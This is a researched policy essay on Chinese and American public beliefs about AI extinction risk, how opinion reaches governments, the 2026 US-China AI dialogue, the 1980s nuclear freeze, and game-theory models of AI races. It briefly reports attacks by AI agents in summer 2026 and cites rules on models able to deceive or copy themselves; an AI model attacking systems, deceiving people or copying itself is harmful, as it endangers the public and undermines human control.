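People in China may be hopeful about AI because new technology has improved their lives. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab notes in *China's AI optimism isn't what it seems* that China had no high-speed railway in 2003 and a 50,000-kilometre network by 2025, and that people who had never held a bank card went straight from cash to paying by phone. Xinhua also suggests that people are optimistic because they see practical benefits and are used to rapid change, and because legal safeguards are stronger. An explanation from state media is weak evidence by itself, but it fits KPMG's results, in which 82% of Chinese respondents said they had experienced or observed benefits from AI.

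People's jobs may also contribute. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* estimates that about 72% of China's workforce has jobs involving physical presence and manual skill, compared with 47% in the United States. Chatbots don't immediately threaten most of those jobs. *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?* (Wei, 2026) begins with the different economic outlooks and job prospects for young people in the two countries.

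Rapid economic growth explains well why people in mainland China have high hopes for AI, but it explains their low level of fear less well. Taiwan also grew rich quickly, and its respondents are almost as confident as those in mainland China that AI will expand the economy, but they see more danger in it. A history of useful technology also doesn't establish whether a much more capable system could escape control, and someone might expect AI to bring prosperity without ever having considered that possibility.

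#### Caution and censorship

Respondents in an authoritarian state may hide opinions that could get them into trouble. Corvino and Li promised anonymity, but students had to submit their WeChat IDs to be paid, so those who distrusted the promise had a reason to give safe answers. On the two questions closest to politics, regulation and cooperation with the United States, large majorities took positions the Chinese government favours. Corvino and Li point out that Americans also support regulation in large numbers, so these answers could be sincere.

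Researchers can measure this kind of caution with a list experiment. They randomly split respondents into two groups, then show one group several harmless statements and the other group the same statements plus a sensitive one. Respondents say only how many statements they agree with, so nobody has to reveal an opinion on any single statement. If the average is 2.1 in the first group and 2.4 in the second, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement. Researchers can compare that figure with the share who agree when asked openly to estimate how many people conceal their opinion.

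The students, the Tsinghua centre's respondents and the Chinese adults in the nine-country survey all answered direct questions about AI, so nobody can calculate how much self-censorship affected their answers. Other evidence suggests that the effect is limited on this subject. *The increasing use of artificial intelligence is stoking privacy concerns in China* (Soo, 2018) reports that the state broadcaster CCTV and Tencent Research surveyed 8,000 people in 2018, and 76.3% saw some forms of AI as a threat to their privacy. The students named surveillance as their greatest concern about AI, though the government uses surveillance technology heavily.

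The spread of answers in the nine-country survey also suggests that Chinese respondents were not all repeating an approved answer to the statement about existential threats, since they would probably have agreed with each other more if they were. Their answers had a standard deviation (a measure of how far answers typically lie from the average) of 1.67, slightly more than the American 1.53. When asked how far they trusted China to behave responsibly in the world, they gave answers that were much closer together, averaging 6.17 out of 7 with a standard deviation of 1.10. It is also unclear which answer about existential threats would be the safe one, because the Chinese government both promotes AI and calls for oversight of its dangers.

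Censorship could still influence opinion without making anyone lie, by limiting what people read. The Center for International Security and Strategy tested how news affects attitudes to the United States. Respondents who first read positive reports about trade between the two countries rated the United States 48 out of 100, and those who read negative reports rated it 35. If a few reports can move opinion by 13 points, years of favourable coverage could make people sincerely optimistic about AI. But the experiment measured attitudes to a country immediately after people read about it, so it doesn't show how much Chinese coverage of AI has changed people's views.

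#### Fear of being left behind

Qian thinks outsiders mistake much of the fear in China for enthusiasm. In an essay first published in the magazine Asterisk, she traces this fear to the reform of state enterprises in the 1990s. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million workers had lost their jobs in the state sector. Many had depended on their work unit for housing, medical care and pensions as well as wages. In the same decade, the economy of the Pearl River Delta in the south grew almost eightfold. Officials described the changes as inevitable, and people learned to blame those who failed to adapt.

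The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, the fear that anyone who misses the current opportunity will never get another. Qian sees it in successive crazes for English, computer programming and now AI. In 2023, more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses. In 2026, thousands of people queued outside technology companies so that engineers could install an AI agent called OpenClaw on their phones, even though the government had warned of security risks.

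Someone might tell a pollster that AI has more benefits than drawbacks when they mean that they can't risk ignoring it. Qian argues that most survey questions can't distinguish this worry from excitement. She accepts that some of the enthusiasm is real, and that one person can feel both.

Surveys about work support part of her argument:

- S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026) found that about half of adults online in both China and the United States thought AI might replace their job. Chinese optimism therefore doesn't come from feeling much safer at work.
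- The Star's *Sink or swim* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of some 11,800 professionals by the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business in Beijing. In it, 85.5% said they might become unemployed within three years because of AI.
- The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported in 2025 that young people's second-biggest concern was "high-quality employment and the impact of AI technology", as quoted by ChinaTalk. About 72% said they worried about it, though the wording combines AI with the job market in general.

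Chinese respondents in the nine-country survey averaged 4.67 on the broader question of whether AI will cause widespread unemployment, below the American average of 5.23. They may expect individuals to lose out while the economy as a whole creates enough work. That would fit Qian's account of the 1990s, when people came to accept layoffs as good for the country though terrible for the workers.

Her evidence is mostly historical, and it doesn't show how many of today's optimistic answers come from a fear of missing out. Researchers could test the idea by asking people whether they would still want AI if nobody else adopted it. People who are simply enthusiastic should say yes, while those afraid of missing out should be relieved to do without it.

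The fear Qian describes is also a fear of losing to other people. It could push a worker to use AI more, just as fear of a rival could push a government to develop it faster. Even if she is right, it wouldn't follow that people in China secretly expect AI to end humanity.

### How much is known about belief in extinction

The student survey and the nine-country survey both suggest that people in China are less likely than Americans to see AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The difference seems much smaller than the gap in optimism. If answers in the nine-country survey followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen American would agree more strongly than a randomly chosen Chinese respondent that AI is an existential threat about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the countries did not differ.

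An average on a seven-point scale still doesn't give the share of people who think AI could end humanity, so it doesn't measure the belief gap. The word "unchecked" is also a problem, because someone can agree that unchecked AI would be dangerous and be confident that the authorities will keep it in check. KPMG found that 69% of Chinese respondents thought current safeguards were sufficient, and Chinese respondents in the nine-country survey had great trust in their state. A question about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, without that condition, might therefore show a larger gap with the United States.

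Belief in existential risk is probably somewhat lower in China, but it would be wrong to call the Chinese public indifferent. Neither survey shows what share of Chinese adults expect AI to cause extinction, or how many would put the issue ahead of prosperity or competition with the United States. Both also predate the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and the arguments that followed over slowing down AI, so they can't show whether those events alarmed people in China as they did many people in the West.

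## Whether public belief changes what governments do

People in China seem less inclined than Americans to see AI as a threat to humanity, but this difference affects a race only if the Chinese government acts on public opinion. The racing argument also depends on public opinion changing policy in the United States, where worried voters are supposed to start a slowdown and disappointed ones to end it. In 2026 the Chinese leader called for safeguards against losing control of AI while the American president resisted new rules, roughly the opposite of what public opinion in each country would suggest.

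### How opinion reaches a government

#### Elections, legislatures and protest

In a democracy, voters can remove leaders, legislators can pass laws or withhold funding, and protesters can make a policy harder to continue. *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Page and Shapiro, 1983) compared shifts in American opinion between 1935 and 1979 with later changes in policy. When policy changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion roughly two-thirds of the time, and more often on issues people cared about.

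That doesn't prove that opinion caused the changes. Leaders also influence what voters think, and a single event can change the minds of both. Few American voters rank AI among the issues that matter most to them, so a politician can disappoint the majority who see a risk without losing many votes. But technology companies care a great deal about AI policy and can pay people to influence it.

#### Fear of unrest in a one-party state

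The Chinese Communist Party fears unrest, which gives the public some influence even without competitive elections. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) measured this in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, a field experiment covering more than 2,000 Chinese counties. They posted requests on county government websites for help getting a welfare payment, and randomly varied the wording. Some posts contained only the request, while others added a threat of collective action with people in the same position, a threat to complain to higher officials, or a statement that the writer was a loyal Communist Party member.

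About a third of counties answered the plain request. Either threat raised that share by roughly eight to ten percentage points. Claiming to be a loyal party member made no clear difference. The threat of collective action also made officials more likely to reply publicly.

The experiment shows that officials respond more to people who might organise or get them into trouble with their superiors. But a county clerk deciding whether to explain a welfare rule has much less at stake than national leaders deciding how fast to develop AI, and those leaders have no superiors to fear.

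Chinese leaders have sometimes changed national policy after protests. In November 2022, people in several cities demonstrated against strict COVID-19 controls, and the government abandoned most of them within weeks. The virus was already spreading and the controls were damaging the economy, so the protests may only have hastened the decision. Even so, the case suggests that public opinion on AI could influence Beijing only if people had a grievance that affected their own lives and were willing to protest about it. Mass unemployment from AI could lead to such protests more easily than fear of extinction could.

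Chinese campaigners would find it hard to build such a movement in advance. *Existential Risk* (Gittings, 2025), an article for the SOAS China Institute in London, notes that Chinese environmental groups avoid crossing political red lines and can challenge local policy more safely than national policy. Frontier AI is a matter of national policy, so Chinese citizens who fear it have few safe ways to put pressure on their government, while Americans can lawfully campaign to stop it.

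### Bargaining at home and abroad

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam compared diplomacy to two games that a leader plays at once. In one game the leader bargains with a foreign government, and in the other with people at home whose consent the deal needs, such as legislators, ministries, companies and voters. A government's "win-set" is the set of all agreements that would get enough support at home. Two governments can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

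Suppose the United States and China are negotiating only how long a joint slowdown should last. The American side would accept between 3 and 12 months, because it thinks anything shorter isn't worth monitoring. The Chinese leadership could persuade its own ministries and companies to accept any length up to 6 months. The two sides could then agree on any length from 3 to 6 months. If the Chinese limit fell to 2 months, they couldn't agree on any length, even if their presidents got on well.

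Putnam argued that win-sets, the ranges of deals that could win approval at home, shrink when people there think they would lose little without an agreement. Someone who doesn't believe that AI could end humanity sees less to lose if talks fail, so a belief gap could narrow the range of possible deals. But the beliefs that matter are those of the people whose consent the leader needs. In China, they include senior party figures, the army, the ministries and the large technology companies, and surveys of the general public do not measure what these groups believe.

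Putnam's account also implies that a negotiator with little freedom at home can refuse a concession by pointing out that the legislature would reject it. A dictator can't use that excuse convincingly. For the same reason, a Chinese negotiator would struggle to claim that an unworried public rules out a slowdown.

More fear at home doesn't always make a deal easier. Frightened Americans might accept a longer slowdown or make more concessions to get one, which would widen the range of deals their side could accept. But they might instead insist on a slowdown of at least 7 months, or on inspections that China would never allow, and leave no deal that both countries would accept. A campaign that raises alarm about both AI and China could easily make a deal harder in this way.

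A leader may also promise something in negotiations and fail to deliver it at home, which Putnam called involuntary defection. In the United States, a formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. A president can make a less formal agreement alone, but the next president can drop it. Trump told Xi in November 2026 that the two countries would "never have a problem" while they were both in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. That gives little assurance to a country considering a slowdown that would outlast Trump's presidency, which had two years left.

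### Opinion and policy in the three largest powers

The public belief figures below come from the surveys in earlier sections. The American and European figures come from the same survey question, which differs from the one used in China.

| | Public belief | Leader's position | Government policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 63% see at least a "moderate" risk that AI will destroy humanity | AI is "almost completely good" (Trump, 2026) | Voluntary accord with companies; limits on chip sales to China |
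| European Union | 55–62% in the three member states polled | Reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority (von der Leyen, 2023) | Binding rules for the most capable models |
| China | The average answer leans towards agreeing that unchecked AI could threaten humanity's existence, less strongly than in the United States | Countries must prevent loss of control (Xi, 2026) | Binding rules, most detailed on content; heavy state investment |

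#### The United States

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being his administration's preferred name for AI. The accord covers internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee at each company. Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. He also vowed that day never to "stifle" AI.

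The accord may still be a response to public worry. A government that wants to reassure voters without slowing an industry has good reason to choose a voluntary agreement, especially if few voters follow the details. But the accord could equally be a response to company leaders, several of whom had just called for a slower pace, or to the attacks by AI agents that summer. Its timing is consistent with all three explanations.

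Trump's Republican Party lost ground in the November midterm elections, yet on 19 November he told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026), though he added that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. This is only weak evidence that voters can't influence AI policy, because most were probably voting on other issues and the new Congress would not sit until January.

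Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, wrote in November that Congress must "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban artificial superintelligence, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Her demand is consistent with the growing worry among Democratic voters, but one representative's post is too little evidence to predict what her party will do.

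Democrats were also preparing to push for stricter controls on chip sales to China, according to William Yang of the International Crisis Group, quoted in The Straits Times. Those controls could slow Chinese developers, but they could also convince Beijing that American calls for restraint apply only to China. The party whose voters worry most about AI may therefore do more to widen support for a slowdown at home than to persuade Beijing to join one.

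#### The European Union

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted a warning from AI researchers and executives about extinction in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023. The European Union (EU) adopted its AI Act in 2024. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and a code of practice for complying with it lists loss of control as one of those risks.

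Public belief does not easily explain the contrast between Europe and Washington. The French and American publics gave almost the same answers in Public First's poll, and Germans and Spaniards were less worried than Americans, yet only the Europeans have binding rules of this kind. Europe has a stronger tradition of regulating products before harm occurs. It also has few frontier developers, so it gives up less by restraining them.

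Commercial competition influences European policy too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the act's rules on high-risk uses, such as AI in recruitment, after companies complained that the law would hold them back. These rules are separate from those on frontier models, but the proposal shows that a government can relax regulation to help its companies compete even when its leader has endorsed a warning about extinction and there is no sign that its voters have become less afraid.

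#### China

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) compiles warnings by Chinese officials. In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum that "reckless competition among countries" would produce a "gray rhino", a large, obvious danger that people ignore. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control.

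The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, selected statements that suggest China would cooperate. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, found similar warnings from experts and officials in both countries, but they too looked for people who acknowledged the danger, and they describe their method as subjective. Neither collection shows how common these views are among Chinese officials. The statements do show that a government can warn of losing control of AI while most of its people say the technology's benefits outweigh its risks.

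Chinese leaders don't seem eager to spread their alarm. Gittings examined a 2023 document in which China's State Council asked whether human civilisation could survive the crises facing it. Later Chinese commentaries rarely discussed that question, and most covered familiar subjects such as China's cultural heritage and the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of investment abroad. The document covers global crises in general, and Gittings mainly studies nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics, so this is only indirect evidence about AI. But if Chinese officials fear AI more than their public does, polls of the public will understate how willing China is to bargain.

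The warnings may also serve China's interests. A country that is behind in AI benefits if the leading country slows down, whether or not the danger is real. Wasil and Durgin report that Chinese statements include calls for equal access to AI and for a governing body within the United Nations framework, both of which would reduce American influence. An official can believe in the danger and also see these advantages.

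China's spending suggests it is trying to speed up AI development. In May 2024 the state set up a third national chip fund of 344 billion yuan, and in August 2025 the State Council launched a programme to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies were ordering few of the advanced Nvidia chips they could still buy under licence, because China was building its own supply.

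Chinese rules restrict AI more tightly than American federal law does, but their most precise demands have little to do with extinction. Under a technical standard from 2024, companies are to "treat with caution" any model able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. The standard is more specific about content, requiring companies to suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day. Rules from 2023 also require security assessments of AI services that could mobilise the public. The Communist Party's fear of collective action therefore influences AI policy, mostly by making developers control what their systems produce.

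### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments expanded their talks on AI three times in 2026 while their publics disagreed about its risks, which suggests that public fear is not the main obstacle to cooperation. At their Beijing summit in May, Trump and Xi agreed to launch an official dialogue on AI, according to CISS, the Tsinghua University centre that also surveys Chinese opinion. CISS and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, had been holding unofficial expert talks on AI since 2019, and neither side needed a change in public opinion to hold them.

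In CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), Bessent said that the United States could hold a "wholesome" dialogue on safety because "we are in the lead". By that reasoning, the country would be less willing to negotiate if a slowdown ended its lead.

The two presidents met again at the White House on 24 September. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes Xi urging safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. They still agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, to hold the next exchange by November, and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that Washington called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to CBS News'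 *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. Each government apparently chose the name that suited its audience at home.

In a speech on 10 November about the dialogue's purpose, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Sharing test methods and incident reports could make a later slowdown easier to verify, but it doesn't require either country to delay a model.

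The dispute over chips continued alongside the talks. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese companies had used by renting computing power abroad. Three days later, in Shenzhen, Xi asked for more coordination on AI safety and for AI always to remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state outlet Global Times. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this with Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. Both sides promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times reported no major breakthrough.

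Bessent reported the most concrete result after he returned home. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

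VOA reports that the written statements after the talks did not include this understanding. The Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems. It also asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the rule would work. In 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had already agreed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding appears to cover more military decisions but is much vaguer.

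These talks are evidence against the idea that low public fear in China makes its government unwilling to discuss AI risk. They don't show that either government would accept a coordinated slowdown, because nothing agreed so far has required either side to give up an advantage that an important group at home wants to keep.

### The nuclear protests of the 1980s

The nuclear arms race is an earlier case in which many people in the West feared a technology while a rival government prevented its own people from campaigning against it. In December 1979 NATO decided to place 572 American nuclear missiles in western Europe unless talks with the Soviet Union made them unnecessary. Hundreds of thousands of people marched against the missiles in Bonn, London and other cities. In June 1982 as many as a million people demonstrated in New York for nuclear disarmament.

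In 1980, the arms researcher Randall Forsberg wrote the founding document of the American nuclear freeze campaign. It called on both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, so supporters could tell critics that they weren't asking the United States to disarm alone. Voters approved freeze proposals in nine of the ten states that voted on them in 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution the next year.

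No comparable movement could grow in the Soviet bloc. The official Soviet Peace Committee organised demonstrations against Western missiles. When a few Muscovites founded an independent group in 1982 to build trust between the superpowers, the authorities detained members and sent one founder, Sergei Batovrin, to a psychiatric hospital. East German officials punished young people who wore a badge calling for swords to be beaten into ploughshares. Opponents of the Western movement therefore argued that it pressured only one side.

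In the short run the protesters lost. NATO began deploying the missiles in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks, and the freeze resolution never became policy. President Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states in 1984. But in December 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which abolished this class of land-based missiles and let each side inspect the other's sites. The US Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5.

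Historians disagree about how much the protests contributed. Lawrence Wittner's *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003) gives them much of the credit, arguing that they pushed Reagan to negotiate and that Western activists influenced Gorbachev's thinking. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) puts more weight on scientists from both sides who met regularly and gave Soviet reformers arguments and technical proposals. Beth Fischer's *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) dates Reagan's change of approach to January 1984, before Gorbachev came to power, and attributes it largely to Reagan's growing fear of accidental nuclear war. Other writers credit the missiles, because they gave the West something to trade.

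These explanations are partly compatible. Protest may have made negotiation politically attractive to Western governments, even though no agreement was reached until there was a Soviet leader who wanted one. Reagan's fear of nuclear war also came partly from the same sources as the public's. He was shaken by *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that about 100 million Americans watched.

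The Soviet side of this history is more useful for thinking about AI. Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests in August 1985 without a mass movement at home demanding it, and allowed American scientists to set up monitoring equipment near the main Soviet test site. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. The Soviet leadership could choose restraint even after silencing its own anti-nuclear campaigners, but it gave up that restraint when its rival didn't join in.

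The precedent has limits. Inspectors could count missiles and watch soldiers destroy them, which is much harder with software. Nuclear weapons also drained the Soviet economy, whereas Chinese leaders expect AI to make theirs grow. The treaty came about six years after the first large marches. Estimates of the American lead over China range from two months to a year, so a public campaign that took that long could produce an agreement only after the race it was meant to prevent.

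## How a race changes when the two sides disagree about the danger

A disagreement about the danger of AI affects a race only if it changes what one side does, regardless of whether public opinion or leaders' views matter more. Researchers study such situations with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They set out each side's options and what each outcome is worth to it, then look for an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice.

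The main models of races for dangerous technology assume that everyone knows how great the danger is. They explain why sides that agree about a risk may take it anyway. With small changes, they can also be used to work out how a less worried rival affects the outcome.

### Races in which everyone agrees about the danger

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described a race between teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. It works as follows:

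1. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions cost time, so a team's score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins.
3. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
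4. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins. At *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead, Δ, and the enmity between the teams, *e*. The second team could overtake by taking fewer precautions, but that would raise the risk of disaster. Overtaking isn't worth that risk if the leader's safety is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If the lead shrinks to 0.15, safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

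Armstrong and colleagues also solved the race for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that don't know even their own. The table uses their formulas with μ set to 1.

| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% chance of disaster | 50% | 80% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 83% |

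These percentages depend on an invented scale for skill and safety, so they are not forecasts. The comparisons between them are more useful. Less enmity makes the race safer in every row, and more teams make it more dangerous. Ignorance makes it safer because a team that doesn't know how it compares with others can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race.

In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They call a race decisive if a small advantage makes victory much more likely. In a less decisive race, a state gains little by cutting corners, so it usually takes more care. People who argue that AI development has no finish line are in effect arguing that the race is not very decisive. If they are right and governments come to agree with them, both sides have less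 reason to take risks.

Luck also changes the effect of information. States that learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut safety to win if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when the race is highly decisive. Secrecy is also dangerous, because a state may overestimate its rival. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build missiles, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles while the Soviet Union had four.

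*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), examines when states choose to deploy a technology. In the model, two states gradually learn to use the technology safely. In each period a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the strongest version it can build. Either state may win or cause a disaster when it deploys, even if it is behind.

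They found that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. A laggard that has a fair chance of winning with poorly understood technology, and would hate to lose, may deploy it at once. The leader may then deploy early too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. A state that is hopelessly behind doesn't take that risk. By contrast, Armstrong and colleagues found that a bigger lead always made the leader safer, because in their model the second team couldn't win by luck.

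### When one side sees less danger

Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase total risk, because states become more willing to use it. In one of their examples, both states deploy their strongest version at every stage if each deployment has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard holds back. Above 20%, the leader waits too, at least until the laggard catches up.

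Both states in the example know the true risk, but a state acts on the risk it perceives. A laggard that underestimates the danger should therefore behave much like one whose technology really is safer. It may deploy when a better-informed laggard would wait, which gives the leader a reason to hurry.

A small extension of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, which is not in their paper, shows roughly how much this could matter. Suppose the leader has a lead of 0.3, an enmity of 0.5 and a safety level of 0.6, and the second team thinks every risk of disaster is a fifth smaller than the leader thinks it is. Overtaking looks less reckless to the second team, so the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.35 to stay ahead.

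To draw level with a leader whose safety level is 0.35, the second team would have to lower its own to 0.05. It would then estimate its chance of disaster at 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%, so winning would be worth 0.24 to it. If it let the leader win, it would estimate the chance of disaster at 0.8 × 0.65, or 52%. It values the leader's success half as much as its own, so this outcome is also worth 0.24. If the leader chose a safety level above 0.35, the second team would prefer to overtake. The leader therefore accepts a 65% chance of disaster by its own estimate, up from 40%, though its view of the danger hasn't changed.

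The closest published result concerns how bad a disaster would be, not how likely it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues let states differ in how much they would lose in a disaster, and suggested that democracies would lose more by their own standards than autocracies. In their model, a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. If states disagree about how likely a disaster is, the effect should be similar, because a state's expected loss depends on both the chance of a disaster and the harm it would do.

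The suggestion that democracies are more careful comes from research on war, where democracies try harder to limit casualties. It may not hold for AI, judging by the positions Xi and Trump took in 2026. But the result doesn't depend on which country is more careful. Whichever side worries less pushes the other to take fewer precautions.

### A worked example

These models are mostly about how carefully each side races. The game below is about whether to race at all, and it allows the sides to disagree about the danger. It is only an illustration, with invented payoffs.

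Each side either slows down or races. The table gives the value of each outcome to one side if there is no catastrophe.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **This side slows** | 0.5 (a tie) | 0.2 (it falls behind) |
| **This side races** | 1 (it races alone) | 0.5 (a tie) |

A catastrophe is worth −4 to each side. Each side has its own estimate, *p*, of the probability of catastrophe if both race. It puts the probability at 0.8*p* if only one side races and at zero if neither does.

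Suppose the rival slows. Slowing down as well is worth 0.5. Racing alone is worth

(1 − 0.8*p*) × 1 + 0.8*p* × (−4) = 1 − 4*p*

Slowing down is better if *p* is above 12.5%.

Now suppose the rival races. The two options are worth

racing: (1 − *p*) × 0.5 + *p* × (−4) = 0.5 − 4.5*p*

slowing: (1 − 0.8*p*) × 0.2 + 0.8*p* × (−4) = 0.2 − 3.36*p*

Slowing down is better only if *p* is above 26.3%. This threshold is higher because a side that slows alone falls behind and removes only a fifth of the risk.

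| Belief about the chance of catastrophe if both race | Best choice if the rival slows | Best choice if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Race | Race |
| 20% | Slow | Race |
| 30% | Slow | Slow |

A side that puts the danger at 20% will slow down only if its rival does too. If the rival puts it at 5%, the rival races whatever happens, so the worried side also races. The worried side expects a bad result either way, but racing (−0.40) is less bad for it than slowing down (−0.47). This is how indifference abroad is supposed to defeat restraint. If the worried side puts the danger at 30%, however, it slows down even though its rival doesn't.

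#### Changing the rival's mind

Persuading the rival that AI is more dangerous might have no effect. If its belief rose from 5% to 10%, it would still race whatever the other side did. Above 12.5%, it would become a conditional supporter too. The game would then have two equilibria, and whether both sides slowed down or both raced would depend on what each expected the other to do.

The sides could also race because one misjudges the other. Suppose the rival puts the danger at 15%, but the side at 20% thinks the rival puts it at 5%. The worried side races because it expects the rival to race. The rival sees this and races too, which makes the worried side's mistaken estimate seem right.

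#### Bargaining with an unworried rival

A rival that puts the danger at 5% would still prefer a joint slowdown, which it values at 0.5, to a joint race, which it values at 0.275. It races because it values racing alone at 0.8. If the other side would otherwise race too, the rival gains from an agreement that both sides can enforce.

A side that puts the danger at 30% has a weaker bargaining position than one that puts it at 20%. The more worried side would slow down even without an agreement, so a rival at 5% can refuse to sign and race alone. Greater fear makes a unilateral slowdown more likely but gives the rival less reason to join it. This assumes that a tie is worth as much when both sides go slowly as when both go fast. A government that wanted AI's economic benefits soon might value a joint slowdown less, and could prefer the race.

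### How much one side can do alone

The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.8. If one side's restraint instead removes half of the total risk, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5*p* when only one side races. Slowing down against a racing rival is then worth 0.2 − 2.1*p*, which beats racing when *p* is above 12.5%. The side that puts *p* at 20% now slows down even though its rival races.

The same change makes racing alone less dangerous. If its rival slows, a side now prefers to slow too only if its belief is above 20%, so the side at exactly 20% is indifferent. A side at 15% would slow if its rival raced and race if its rival slowed. Each side would then want the other to be the one that slows.

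At the other extreme, suppose one side's restraint removes none of the risk. Catastrophe is then equally likely whether that side slows or races, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its choice, and slowing only puts it behind. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a different model, in which the fear of coming second can lead competitors to deploy early no matter how large the catastrophe would be. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could instead lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The worked example can produce either result, depending on how frightened a side is and how much of the risk it can remove by itself.

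Whether a unilateral slowdown is pointless therefore depends on how much one side's restraint reduces the total risk. Nobody has measured this for AI, but several things affect it.

If two developers contributed equally to the risk, either could remove about half of it by stopping. With five, each could remove only about a fifth, leaving about four-fifths, which matches the figure of 0.8. A country whose laws cover most of the leading developers can therefore remove more of the risk by itself than any single company can.

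The danger may come mainly from the most capable AI system in existence, as the economists Fudenberg and Koh assume in a September 2026 model. In their model, a firm that is behind does not reduce the risk by stopping. If two firms are level and only one stops, the risk is as high as if both kept racing. A leader that stops does reduce the risk, but only until its rival overtakes it.

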